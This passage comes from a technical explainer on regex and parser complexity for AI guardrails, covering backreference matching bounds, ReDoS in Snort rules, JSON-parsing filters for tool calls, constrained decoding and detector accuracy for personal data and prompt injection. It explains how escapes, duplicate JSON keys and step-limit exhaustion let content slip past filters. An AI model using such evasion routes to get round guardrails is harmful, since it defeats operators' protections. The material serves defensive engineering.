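pattern:  ^\w*(\w)\w*(\w)\w*@(\w*(\1|\2)\w*,)*$
```

The first two groups capture any two districts before the @ sign, and every list after it must contain at least one of them. The pattern matches when the groups capture "b" and "d", because each of the five lists contains one or the other. With only one station, the pattern would be `^\w*(\w)\w*@(\w*\1\w*,)*$`, which does not match because no letter is in all five lists.

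The same construction works for any map and any number of stations, with one group and one backreference for each station. Kumabe and Uezato write the places as binary numbers, so a map can have more places than there are letters. The general problem, called *dominating set*, is NP-complete. Trying every choice soon becomes impractical because there are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 stations in 100 districts.

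The construction also shows that the exponent of n probably has to grow with the pattern. Because the pattern's length is proportional to the number of stations, an algorithm that took f(m) × n^c steps, with the same c for every pattern, would also solve dominating set with a fixed exponent. Complexity theorists consider this very unlikely, however fast f grows. A service that accepts patterns with backreferences from strangers therefore lets them raise the exponent by submitting longer patterns.

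### How low can the exponent go for a fixed pattern?

In the trusted-pattern setting, the operator fixes k. Kumabe and Uezato prove that the n^(2k+1) time bound then cannot be improved to O(n^(2k−ε)), for any ε > 0, if a version of the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture holds. The conjecture concerns 2k collections, each containing N lists of zeros and ones. The task is to choose one list from each collection so that, in every position, at least one chosen list has a 0. The conjecture is that no algorithm is substantially faster than trying all N^(2k) combinations. This assumption is weaker than the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it can be true even if that hypothesis is false.

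The exponent is 2k because a capture has two ends, and each end can make a choice. Take the collections {011, 001} and {101, 100}. The text contains this unit several times, with the first collection written backwards:

```
#110#100#@#101#100#
```

In the first copy, the group can capture any stretch that crosses the @ sign and runs from one # to another. Capturing `#100#@#101#`, for example, selects the list just before it, 011 (written "110"), and the list just after it, 100. In each later copy, the pattern matches the captured text plus one more character on each side. At least one of the two new characters must be 0, and the longer stretch becomes the new capture.

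| Copy | Captured text | New characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `#100#@#101#` | – |
| 2 | `0#100#@#101#1` | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | `10#100#@#101#10` | 1 and 0 |
| 4 | `110#100#@#101#100` | 1 and 0 |

All three checks succeed, so 011 and 100 are a solution. With k variables, the pattern can choose from 2k collections in the same way.

This proof relies on patterns in which several groups write to the same variable and some of those groups contain a reference to it. Nogami and colleagues know of only one engine, .NET's, that supports such patterns. They proved a similar lower bound for ordinary backreferences, but it rules out only algorithms whose running time grows moderately with m. It does not rule out an algorithm that is fast in n and exponential in m.

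Matching a pattern with even two variables, each used once, probably takes more than near-linear time. Kumabe and Uezato give a fixed pattern that finds three people who all know each other, in a text containing two copies of everyone's list of acquaintances. The pattern captures two names from one person's list, then finds the first name's own list in the second copy and checks that it contains the second name. Finding such a triangle is a well-studied problem, conjectured to take at least E^(1+δ) steps for some δ > 0, where E is the number of acquaintance pairs. If so, matching this pattern against a text of length n takes at least about n^(1+δ) steps.

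### A single backreference

Matching is faster for patterns of the form `A(B)C\1D`, where A, B, C and D are regular expressions. Nogami and Terauchi found that 1,659 (57%) of 2,909 patterns with backreferences from JavaScript and Python packages had this form. The general algorithm takes O(mn³) time on these patterns, and Nogami and Terauchi reduced this to O(m²n²) in 2025.

Their algorithm starts from the text instead of the pattern. The captured string must occur at least twice in the text, so the algorithm lists the repeated strings and tests each as a possible capture. For each candidate, the backreference is a known string, and an NFA can check the rest in O(mn) time. But a text can have about n² repeated strings, so this method alone still takes cubic time.

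To avoid the extra factor of n, the program tests many repeats together. In "mississimiss", the strings "m", "mi" and "mis" each occur twice and always continue to "miss", so the program can test all four strings in one pass. A repeat needs its own pass only if it is followed by different characters in different places, counting the end of the text as a distinct character. "mississimiss" has eight such repeats, and a text of n characters has at most n − 1. Each pass takes O(m²n) time because the program must follow the NFA for C from every possible state.

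Kumabe and Uezato's algorithm, presented at ICALP 2026, takes O(n log² n) time for a fixed pattern. It applies whenever a match can use at most one backreference, even if the pattern contains several as alternatives. The algorithm first rewrites the pattern as a list of patterns of the form `A(B)C\1D`. It then lengthens the capture for as long as the same characters follow both copies. If the copies end up side by side, a separate method handles them. Otherwise, different characters follow the two copies, so for any two starting positions the capture can only be the longest string that begins at both.

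A *suffix tree*, a branching index of every ending of the text, groups starting positions where the same string begins. At each fork, the program takes every position in the smaller branch and looks for a partner in the larger one. Each time a position is in the smaller branch, joining the larger one at least doubles the size of its group, so the program searches from each position at most log₂ n times. It therefore makes O(n log n) searches, each taking O(log n) time.

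For a text of 20,000 characters, n log² n is only about 4 million, but the constant factor can be as large as 2^(O(m⁴)), or 2^(O(m²)) if the pattern already has the form `A(B)C\1D`. To find partners quickly, the program summarises each stretch of text in a table that records, for every pair of NFA states, whether the stretch can take the NFA from one to the other. With ten states the table has 100 cells, so the bound allows for 2^100 possible tables.

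If the constant for a pattern of length 10 were 2^100, this algorithm would be faster than the quadratic one only on texts longer than about 10^32 characters. Some patterns produce far fewer tables. In Kumabe and Uezato's example, an automaton for texts with exactly two "a"s produces only four of 65,536 possible tables. But for now the algorithm is a theoretical result. Kumabe and Uezato consider it complicated enough that simplifying it is a research problem of its own, and they do not know whether an algorithm can be near-linear in n and polynomial in m.

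| Backreferences in the pattern | Best known bound | Conditional limit |
|---|---|---|
| k variables, any number of uses | O(mn^(2k+1)) | not O(n^(2k−ε)) |
| Two variables, one use each | O(mn^5) | probably not near-linear |
| One variable, several uses, none in a loop | O(m²n²) | not O(n^(2−ε)) if polynomial in m |
| One variable, one use | O(m²n²), or O(n log² n) with a huge constant | none known |

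The bound in the third row comes from a 2026 algorithm by Uezato that Nogami and colleagues cite. It is also unknown whether a fixed pattern with a single variable used exactly twice can be matched in near-linear time.

### Slow backreferences in backtracking engines

Most engines that accept backreferences today use backtracking. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (Liu, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) studies how backreferences slow these engines down. Existing pattern checkers treat every step as taking constant time, but a backreference may compare thousands of characters in one step.

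On a text of n "a"s, `(a*)\1b` fails because there is no "b". The group first captures all n letters, then gives them back one at a time. While the capture is longer than half the text, the backreference fails immediately because too few characters remain. After that, the engine makes j comparisons for a capture of length j before failing to find a "b". Liu and colleagues put the total for one starting position at n²/8 + 7n/4 steps, or about 50 million for 20,000 letters. A search without shortcuts repeats the work from every later letter, which raises the total to about n³/24.

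For a backreference to add to the running time in this way, its group must be able to capture long strings, and the engine must evaluate it many times. Liu and colleagues identify three types of pattern that do both:

| Type | Simple example | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(a*)\1b` | One, inside the group |
| 2 | `(a*)ca*\1b` | One inside the group and one between it and the backreference |
| 3 | `(a*ca*)\1b` | Two inside the group |

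Older checkers look for overlapping loops such as `a*a*`. They miss the first type because it has only one loop, and the other two because the "c" separates the loops. The researchers' detector builds an automaton with a memory for captures, searches it for the three types, and generates a text that makes matching slow for each one it finds. It checked most patterns in less than a tenth of a second.

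Of 11,385 different patterns in the rules of Snort, the network monitor, 288 contained backreferences, and the detector could analyse 278 of these. It found 45 vulnerable patterns: 9 of the first type, 36 of the second and none of the third. The second type is common because many Snort rules have `.*` before the backreference. An older checker would classify 15 of the 45 as safe. The other 30 also had overlapping loops, and a text that triggered both faults could make matching time grow with n³ instead of n².

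With attack texts of about 3,000 characters, two of the rules took 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to check one network packet. In two other cases, the researchers made the engine reach its step limit, so Snort skipped the rule and missed the malicious content later in the packet. All the tested rules came from Snort, so the proportion of vulnerable patterns may differ in guardrails. The detector can also miss patterns in which one captured group refers to another.

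Fixing the rest of a pattern does not remove the time spent matching its backreference. Kumabe and Uezato describe a 2019 vulnerability, CVE-2019-25103, in which a pattern with a backreference could take cubic time. The patch removed some redundant loops, but the new pattern still takes quadratic time because the engine tries every possible capture.

### Comparing the pieces in ordinary code

An operator can often avoid the backreference by using an automaton to find the pieces and a few lines of code to compare them. Suppose a rule should flag any line that gives a password identical to the username, such as "user=admin pass=admin". With a backreference, the rule is

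```
\buser=(\w+)\b.*\bpass=\1\b
```

A linear-time engine can find the labels instead, and the code can remember the usernames:

```
for each line of the text:
    names = empty table
    for each match of \b(user|pass)= from left to right:
        value = the word characters that follow the match
        if value is empty: continue
        if the label is "user":
            if value is not in names:
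                names[value] = position where value ends
        else if value is in names
                and names[value] <= position where the label starts:
            flag the text
```

The label pattern has a length of about 11, so finding the labels in a text of 20,000 characters takes at most about 220,000 state steps. No search needs to read past the end of its label, so finding every match does not add a factor of n. Each value begins after an equals sign and contains none, so the values cannot overlap and the program reads at most 20,000 characters of them. If it stores the usernames in a tree with one branch per letter, looking up a value takes one step per character, which adds at most another 20,000 steps in total.

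| Method | Steps for 20,000 characters |
|---|---|
| General algorithm, O(mn³) | up to 1.6 × 10^14 |
| Nogami and Terauchi, O(m²n²) | up to 1.6 × 10^11 |
| Backtracking, on "user=a " repeated | about 3 × 10^7 |
| Automaton and code | up to 2.6 × 10^5 |

The first two rows assume m = 20 and leave out constant factors. In the third row, the engine finds 2,857 usernames and, after each one, searches the rest of the line for a password.

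The code gives the same answer as the backreference because the two `\b` marks after the values leave only one possible capture for each label. Without them, the rule `user=(\w+).*pass=\1` would also match "user=admin pass=apple". The engine shortens the capture to "a", matches "dmin " with `.*`, and finds another "a" after "pass=". The code compares whole values and does not flag this line, which is probably what the operator wanted. But an existing rule may rely on partial captures, so this is worth checking before converting it.

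The code searches only for the labels because a pattern that included the value, such as `user=\w+`, could miss a username. In "user=user=root pass=root", the first match would be "user=user", which includes part of the second label, so the code would never check the username "root". The position check handles texts such as "user=pass=pass", where the username is part of the next label. If the original rule ignored case, the code has to convert both values to lower case before comparing them.

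The method is harder to apply when nothing in the text marks where a piece begins and ends. For `(.+)\1`, almost any stretch of text could be the capture, so comparing every pair of stretches would be slower than the algorithms above. The task is manageable if the length is fixed. To find a passage of at least 50 characters that occurs twice without overlap, a program can store the first position of each 50-character stretch and flag the text if the same stretch begins again at least 50 characters later. A text of 20,000 characters has 19,951 such stretches. A single automaton for the same rule would need more than 10^70 states.

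## Can nested structures be checked at a guaranteed cost?

An ordinary program can check in one pass whether brackets are balanced at any depth, which no finite automaton can do. For one type of bracket, the program adds 1 to a counter at each opening bracket and subtracts 1 at each closing bracket. The text is balanced if the counter never falls below 0 and ends at 0. The counter has no upper limit, so this program is not a finite automaton.

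With two or more types, the program needs a stack, a list in which it adds and removes entries only at one end, the top. This version checks the square brackets and braces of a JSON text and allows at most D levels:

```
stack = empty
for each character c outside quoted strings:
    if c is [ or {:
        if stack has D entries: return TOO DEEP
        push c
    if c is ] or }:
        if stack is empty or its top does not match c: return INVALID
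        pop
return VALID if stack is empty, otherwise INVALID
```

The program returns INVALID on `[{]}` because it reads "]" while "{" is on top of the stack. Each character causes at most one push or pop, so the check takes O(n) time.

### Automata with a stack

A *pushdown automaton* is a finite automaton with a stack. Each move depends on the current state, the top stack entry and, unless the move reads no input, the next character. A move can push entries onto the stack or pop the top one. Pushdown automata recognise exactly the context-free languages, which are the sets of strings that context-free grammars describe.

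A *deterministic* pushdown automaton never has more than one possible move. The sets of strings it can recognise are called *deterministic context-free languages*, and JSON is one of them. The automaton may pop many entries after reading a single character, but it can't pop more than it has pushed, so the total time is still O(n) for a fixed grammar.

With finite automata, nondeterminism adds no power, but with a stack it does. To recognise palindromes of even length, a pushdown automaton can push the first half and compare the second half with the stack, but it has to guess where the middle is. No deterministic one can do this. Thompson's method of merging attempts in the same state does not carry over directly, because two such attempts may have different stacks. (Palindromes are still easy to check in linear time, by comparing the first character with the last and working inwards.)

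Rajeev Alur and P. Madhusudan introduced *visibly pushdown languages* in 2004. In these languages, the character alone determines whether the automaton pushes, pops or leaves the stack unchanged. All attempts on the same text then have stacks of the same height, so any nondeterministic automaton of this kind can be converted into a deterministic one. Rules can also be combined by intersection and complement, as in the email exception, if the same characters push and pop in each rule.

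Deterministic context-free languages do not allow this in general. One deterministic pushdown automaton can check that a text consists of some "a"s, then equally many "b"s, then any number of "c"s. Another can check that it consists of any number of "a"s, then some "b"s, then equally many "c"s. No single pushdown automaton can check both conditions.

Raw JSON is not a visibly pushdown language, because a bracket inside a quoted string must not push onto the stack. It becomes one after a *lexer*, a small finite automaton, groups the characters into strings, numbers and punctuation.

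### Parsing with an arbitrary grammar

Textbook algorithms for arbitrary context-free grammars take O(n³) time. The CYK algorithm, from the 1960s, builds a table of which parts of the grammar can produce each stretch of the text. For each stretch, it tries every way of splitting it in two. A text of 20,000 characters has about 1.3 × 10^12 such splits.

Earley's algorithm of 1970 also takes O(n³) time in the worst case. Vo, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Comparison of General Context-Free Parsers* that it takes O(n²) time on unambiguous grammars, which give each text at most one structure, and O(n) on many deterministic ones. No one knows whether every unambiguous grammar has a linear-time parser. Inaba (2026) proves in *Average-Case Parsing of Unambiguous Context-Free Grammars* that parsing with these grammars takes O(n^1.5) time on average for random texts. However,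 an attacker's texts are not random, and the worst case is still O(n²).

In 1975, Leslie Valiant showed how to parse an input of n tokens in about the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices, O(n^ω). OpenAI proved in 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm for that bound. Parsing therefore takes about n^2.25 steps in theory, but Valiant's method is very slow in practice. Vo and colleagues' implementation, which multiplies matrices in a simpler way, took 796 milliseconds to parse arithmetic expressions of 20 to 100 tokens, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for CYK and 0.19 for Earley.

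The main evidence that general parsing cannot be much faster comes from *If the Current Clique Algorithms are Optimal, so is Valiant's Parser* (Abboud, Backurs and Vassilevska Williams, 2015). A *k-clique* is a group of k points in a network that are all connected to each other. The best method known at the time for finding one among N points takes about N^(ωk/3) steps. The paper constructs one fixed grammar for which a parser faster than n^ω would also find large cliques faster than this method. An earlier result by Lillian Lee needed a grammar far larger than the text.

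This reduction is still valid, but it limits parsing only if finding cliques is as hard as it seemed in 2015. Several similar assumptions failed within weeks of one another in 2026. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refutes one of them but still gives N^(ωk/3) as the time for finding cliques in ordinary networks. However, *Precedence Constraint Scheduling on a Fixed Number of Machines* (2026) lists k-Clique among the hypotheses that new algorithms challenge. The lower bound on parsing may no longer be justified.

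| Kind of language | Example | Worst-case time for a fixed grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Visibly pushdown | Balanced brackets | O(n) |
| Deterministic context-free | Raw JSON | O(n) |
| Unambiguous context-free | Even-length palindromes | O(n²) in general, often less |
| Any context-free | – | O(n³), or about n^2.25 in theory |

A guardrail that checks JSON needs only a deterministic parser. On JSON texts of 15,000 to 30,000 characters, Vo and colleagues measured 5 to 8 milliseconds for a deterministic parser and 340 to 390 milliseconds for Earley's algorithm. Specialised parsers are faster still. *LL(1) Parsing with Derivatives and Zippers* (2019) reports that one parser took about 15 milliseconds to process a megabyte and another took about 40.

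### A filter for tool calls

Suppose a model calls a tool that sends email, with these arguments:

```
{"to": "jane@example.com",
 "message": {"text": "Hi\npassword: fig7\nSSN 123\u002d45-6789",
             "tags": ["hr", "new"]}}
```

In a JSON string, `\n` stands for a line break and `\u002d` for a hyphen, so the email will contain the word "password" at the start of a line and a complete social security number. NVIDIA's two rules find neither in the raw text. The password rule begins with `\b`, but the "n" of `\n` comes directly before "password", so there is no word boundary. This can happen without any attempt at evasion. The social security number rule fails because the raw text has `\u002d` in place of the first hyphen.

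A filter that parses first avoids both errors:

1. Reject the call if its arguments exceed the length limit.
2. Parse them with a deterministic parser that has a depth cap. Reject the call if this fails.
3. Decode each string by replacing escapes such as `\n` with the characters they stand for.
4. Run the rules on each decoded string with a linear-time engine.

| Text in the arguments | Regex on the raw text | Parse, decode, then match |
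|---|---|---|
| `"SSN 123-45-6789"` | found | found |
| `"SSN 123\u002d45-6789"` | missed | found |
| `"Hi\npassword: fig7"` | missed | found |
| `["123-45", "-6789"]` | missed | missed |

Both methods miss the last example, which matters if the tool joins the two pieces.

Parsing also prevents false alarms in rules about particular fields. Suppose the operator wants to block emails to other.com. A regex that looks for `"to": "[^"]*@other\.com"` in the raw text also blocks an email to Jane if it quotes, in a nested object, an older message that was sent to other.com. The parser records which object each value belongs to, so the filter can check only the outermost "to" field.

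Checking only the strings would miss a card number stored as a JSON number, without quotation marks, which a regex on the raw text would find. The filter should run its rules on numbers and field names too.

The total number of operations is easy to bound. Suppose the guardrail from the earlier example, whose 50 rules have a combined m of 3,000, checks arguments of 20,000 characters. Parsing and decoding take about 60,000 operations, or three per character: one to read it, at most one push or pop, and at most one to write the decoded character.

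Decoding never makes a string longer, since every escape is longer than the character it stands for. Starting a new search for each value takes about as much work as reading one more character, but the rules make up for this by skipping the quotation mark, comma or other punctuation next to the value. Matching therefore takes at most m × n = 3,000 × 20,000 = 6 × 10^7 state steps, and parsing adds about 0.1%.

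### Depth caps and memory

The stack needs only one bit per open bracket to distinguish "[" from "{", so 20,000 open brackets fit in 2.5 kilobytes. But many parsers call a function again for each level of nesting, and these calls share a limited area of memory. If each call takes 100 bytes, a million opening brackets need 100 megabytes, which may crash the program.

A depth cap prevents this. With a stack, the cap can be well above the depth of genuine calls and still require very little memory. A cap of 20 levels needs 20 stack entries, whereas a finite automaton with the same cap needs more than two million states.

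Parsed data can take many times as much memory as the text, and the depth cap does not limit its size. In Python, for example, the two characters `[]` become an object of more than 50 bytes. The length limit has to be low enough for the parsed data to fit in memory.

### Text that does not parse, or parses in two ways

If the arguments don't parse or are nested too deeply, the filter has not completed its check, so it should reject the call and return an error so that the model can try again. Passing the text on because no rule matched would be unsafe, since the tool's parser may be more tolerant and accept, say, a comment or an extra comma. Repairing the text is also risky if the tool still receives the original and repairs it differently.

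Two parsers can also accept the same text and read it differently:

```
{"to": "jane@example.com", "to": "sam@other.com"}
```

The JSON standard recommends unique field names but does not require them. When a name is repeated, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the filter keeps the first and the tool keeps the last, the filter checks Jane's address and the email goes to Sam. Such differences are hard to rule out because so many parsers exist. Vo and colleagues cite a count of more than 29,800 GitHub repositories that contain a JSON parser, and they warn that hand-written parsers are more prone to subtle bugs.

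The filter should reject repeated field names. It can also write new JSON from the data it has checked and send that to the tool instead of the original, so the tool receives no unusual syntax that it might parse differently from the filter. The filter should copy numbers digit by digit, because converting a 20-digit account number to the usual floating-point format would change it. To mask a value, the filter replaces it in the parsed data before writing the new JSON.

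Sometimes the arguments arrive as a JSON text inside a JSON string, so the filter has to parse and decode twice. Each extra layer takes another O(n) pass, so the filter should limit the number of layers as well as the nesting depth.

### Enforcing the form during generation

An operator who runs the model can also prevent it from writing malformed calls. A language model produces text in *tokens*, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 entries. At each step, the model gives every token a probability, and the software picks one. In *constrained generation*, the software first sets the probability to zero for any token that could not continue the text in a way that fits a given regular expression or grammar. The list of permitted tokens is called a *mask*.

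The simplest way to compute the mask is to test every token in the vocabulary at every step. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) showed how to avoid this for regular expressions. Before generation starts, their program finds the tokens that the pattern's DFA can read from each state and stores them in an index. During generation, it only has to track the DFA's state and look up the mask, which takes constant time on average.

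Their example is a pattern for decimal numbers, `([0-9]*)?\.?[0-9]*`, with a vocabulary of five tokens:

| Text so far | Permitted tokens |
|---|---|
| No decimal point yet | ".", "42", ".2", "1" |
| Contains a decimal point | "42", "1" |

The fifth token, "A", is never permitted. If the model picks ".2", the DFA passes the decimal point within the token, so the second row applies to the next step.

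The index needs an entry for each DFA state, so a pattern with a large DFA can exhaust time or memory before generation starts. This is the risk behind vLLM's compilation faults. With a grammar, the mask can also depend on the whole stack. For example, the token `]}` is valid only if the top entry is "[" and the one below it is "{". There are infinitely many possible stacks, so a program can't store a mask for each.

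XGrammar, a library that vLLM can use, originally checked nested structures with a pushdown automaton. For each position in the grammar, it sorts the vocabulary in advance into tokens that are always valid, tokens that are never valid, and a small group whose validity depends on the stack. During generation, it only has to check the last group.

This preparation is slow when every request comes with a different set of tools. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the pushdown automaton with an Earley parser, postpones much of the preparation until a mask is needed, and reuses results between grammars that share parts. On a set of tool calls, preparation took about 10 milliseconds instead of more than 1,000, and responses took at most 6% longer than without constraints. It also avoids writing out large counted repetitions, such as a maximum string length. In a test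 on about 11,000 JSON schemas (descriptions of permitted fields and values), this change alone cut average preparation time from 535 milliseconds to 5.

The other widely used engine, llguidance, also uses an Earley parser and does little work in advance. Published comparisons of the two disagree. The table gives the average time to compute one mask, as reported in *GRID* (2026), *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026), and *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

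| Test | llguidance | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|
| 315 JSON schemas (*GRID*) | 20 µs | 101 µs |
| Lists of 10 to 10,000 tool names (*Trie Automata*) | 73–141 µs | 5–10 µs |
| JSON schemas, three vocabularies (*Parser Stack Classification*) | about 72 µs | 26,000–54,000 µs |

All three papers present competing methods, and their results vary too much to show which engine is faster in general. The XGrammar figures in the last row are hundreds of times higher than the one in the first, probably because the versions or configurations differed.

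*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect on a whole system by running vLLM 0.23 with and without a JSON constraint. With eight replies generated at once, the constraint reduced output from 1,155 to 908 tokens a second for Qwen3-8B, and from 1,121 to 1,063 for Llama-3.1-8B. That adds about 1.9 and 0.4 milliseconds, respectively, to each step, which takes about 7 milliseconds without the constraint.

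Two of these papers use finite automata to speed up masking. For a fixed list of names, *Trie Automata* describes a tree-shaped automaton with masks computed in advance, so each lookup takes 0.65 microseconds. For grammars, *Parser Stack Classification* proves that the stacks on which a deterministic parser accepts any given token form a regular language. Whether the parser accepts `]}`, for example, depends only on the top two stack entries. Its program combines the automata for all tokens into one DFA, which reads the stack and returns the complete mask. This took about 2.3 microseconds per token.

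However, the preparation took 28 to 53 seconds for an average JSON schema, and up to 80 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory for the database language SQL. The method therefore suits a fixed set of tools better than grammars that strangers supply.

### What the grammar guarantees

If the engine is correct and the model finishes its reply, the reply fits the grammar. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that enforcing the grammar does not guarantee that the model will finish or that the content is right. A reply that reaches its length limit can stop in the middle of an object, so the receiving program still has to parse it.

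Masking can also change what the model writes. Suppose an unmasked model begins 60% of its replies with token A and 40% with token B, and that its replies are always valid after B but only 1% of the time after A. About 98.5% of its valid replies begin with B. With masking, 60% begin with A, because the mask permits both first tokens and forces a valid ending later. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that matching the proportions among the unmasked model's valid replies would require weighting each token by the chance that the unmasked model would complete a valid reply after it.

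The effect of constraints on accuracy depends on the model and the task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes lost accuracy as the real drawback of constraints. But in the tests for *Parser Stack Classification*, a schema raised the share of exactly correct JSON answers from 55.6% to 68.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that often makes formatting mistakes.

A well-formed tool call can still contain a password or go to the wrong recipient. An operator can add some content rules to the grammar, because a deterministic pushdown automaton and a DFA can run side by side as a single deterministic pushdown automaton. These rules could prevent the model from writing "123-45-6789" in any string, but it could still write the same digits with spaces. Constraints apply only to text that the operator's own model generates, so user messages and retrieved documents must still go through the filter.

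## How much of a guardrail's work can pattern rules do?

Pattern rules have two separate limits. They can't recognize sets of strings that are not regular, such as balanced brackets, though a stack or a few lines of ordinary code solves that problem. They also can't classify a text correctly when the answer depends on context outside the text. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) gives the example of "Delete all previous output", which is harmless in a disk utility manual but can be an attack in a news article that a system retrieves for a model. A stronger pattern language doesn't help, because any program that sees only this sentence has to give the same answer in both cases.

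The second limit is that nobody can write down every message a filter should forbid. This has little to do with regular languages, because once a filter limits the length of messages, any set of them is finite and therefore regular. Similarly, a list of every person's name could be written as a regular expression, but no operator has such a list, and many names are also ordinary words.

How much this matters in practice depends on what the filter is looking for. Three measures describe a filter's accuracy. *Recall* is the share of the items it should flag that it does flag. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags.

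### Personal data

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on 100 invented resumes averaging 523 characters. The resumes contained 900 pieces of personal data, nine in each, and 600 terms such as skills and employers that had to stay visible. One filter used only patterns, while the other three also used a small trained model that finds people's names.

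| Filter | Personal data caught | Median time | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms | 0.49 ms |
| Presidio, plus three patterns | 100% | 37.59 ms | 49.96 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms | 43.42 ms |
| Name model without Presidio, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms | 17.10 ms |

None of the filters hid any of the 600 terms. The patterns caught every email address, phone number, street address, ZIP code and date of birth, but missed the names of all the references, the people applicants list as contacts. They found the applicants' names only because the system already had those names and gave them to all four filters. Without that help, the patterns would have caught six of the nine items in each resume, or 67%.

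The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a script generated all the resumes in one layout. The name model had to recognise only the five different names in the references, since the system already had the others. The model also needed a list of words to ignore, because it labelled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person's name.

Presidio did far worse on other data. It uses patterns for fixed formats and a trained model for names, as *Hardening x402* (2026) explains, so its results reflect both. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *PIIBench* (2026), it scored only 0.14 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. This was still the best score of the systems tested, helped by Presidio's patterns for formats such as email addresses. The test counted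 a detection only if its boundaries and label were exactly right.

Patterns can also flag too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that Presidio caught 75% of the personal data in mathematics tutoring transcripts, but three out of four alarms were wrong. Ordinary numbers in the exercises looked like identifiers. Only 51% of the date-of-birth alarms in *SurrogateShield* (2026) were correct, because the rule matches any date.

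A narrower pattern often solves this problem. Yashwant and colleagues' rule matches a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so it doesn't match employment dates. It will miss a birth date introduced in any other way, but the operator can see this from the pattern and decide whether it matters.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. It has no fixed format, and pattern rules catch much less of it. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, compared three detectors, mainly on 524 texts in four languages, of which 248 were attacks:

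| Detector | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 hand-written patterns | 99.2% | 14.1% | not given | under 1 ms |
| Linear classifier | 88.5% | 96.0% | 11.2% | 0.13 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, a small neural network from Meta | 88.7% | 44.4% | 5.1% | 49 ms |

The figures for the patterns probably come from a larger set of texts. A recall of 14.1% on 248 attacks means 35 correct alarms, and a single false alarm would reduce precision to 97.2%. Even so, the figures show that narrow patterns tend to raise few alarms, nearly all of them correct.

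The linear classifier looks for up to 15,000 sequences of three to five characters, each with a weight learned from 5,000 examples. It adds up the weights of the sequences that occur in a text and flags the text if the total is above a threshold. Corll matched the attacks in the training data with harmless texts of similar language, topic and length, so that the classifier could not rely on those features to tell them apart.

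This classifier's decision depends only on which of those sequences occur in a text, so the set of texts it flags is a regular language. Its advantage over the 75 patterns therefore comes from thousands of weights that no person would work out by hand, not from a more powerful language.

The classifier still often flags discussions of attacks as attacks. It flagged 51.9% of 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quoted attacks, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. Raising the classifier's threshold reduced its rate to 12.3%, but a higher threshold also tends to let more attacks through.

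Rai tested detectors on 659 records, each containing a user's question and a retrieved text. A separate test used 120 pairs of texts in which the same sentence was harmless in one and an attack in the other.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Both texts in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
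| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Rai's model | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

These patterns caught far more than Corll's but raised many more false alarms. Some of the trained models did worse than the patterns on one or both measures, so a neural network is not always an improvement. Rai's model did best, and it was the only detector in the table that read both the user's question and the retrieved text. The question helped mainly in ambiguous cases. Without it, recall on the 659 records fell only to 98.7%, and the false-positive rate rose to 3.8%.

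Rai's training and test data came from the same generator, which favours Rai's model. On 300 passages from another collection, which contained false statements instead of instructions, the patterns caught none and Rai's model caught 0.7%. The model had caught 14.3% before its special training.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) found a similar weakness in another trained classifier. The classifier caught 533 of 811 attacks (65.7%) and raised false alarms on 24 of 418 harmless prompts. In repeated runs, it missed only attacks of types absent from its training data. A trained classifier generalises further than a list of patterns, but both depend on someone having collected the right examples.

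Rewording or re-encoding a text can defeat any rule that checks only its surface, but pattern rules can still contribute to a larger system. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a combination of detectors on 50 business documents, 30 of which contained attacks. The combination caught 22 of the attacks and flagged two of the 20 harmless documents, and much of its recall came from regex rules.

### Why small false-positive rates matter

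Test sets usually contain about as many attacks as harmless texts, whereas real traffic is mostly harmless. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack and a service receives a million messages. At the rates Rai measured, this would happen:

| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 1,000 | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 688 | about 129,000 |
| Rai's model | 994 | about 26,000 |

Even with the better detector, about 96% of the alarms would be false. For this reason, *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares personal-data detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1% on a collection of real chats. It notes that detectors with good scores on standard tests can still flag a lot of harmless traffic.

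Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells guardrails, argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that any guardrail that misses less harm will block more harmless text, take longer or make the replies less useful. Their examples include medical and legal questions that share words with harmful requests, and such questions are a particular problem for pattern rules. An operator can measure how much harmless text a new rule would block by running it on ordinary messages in a mode that only records matches.

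### Cost and worst-case guarantees

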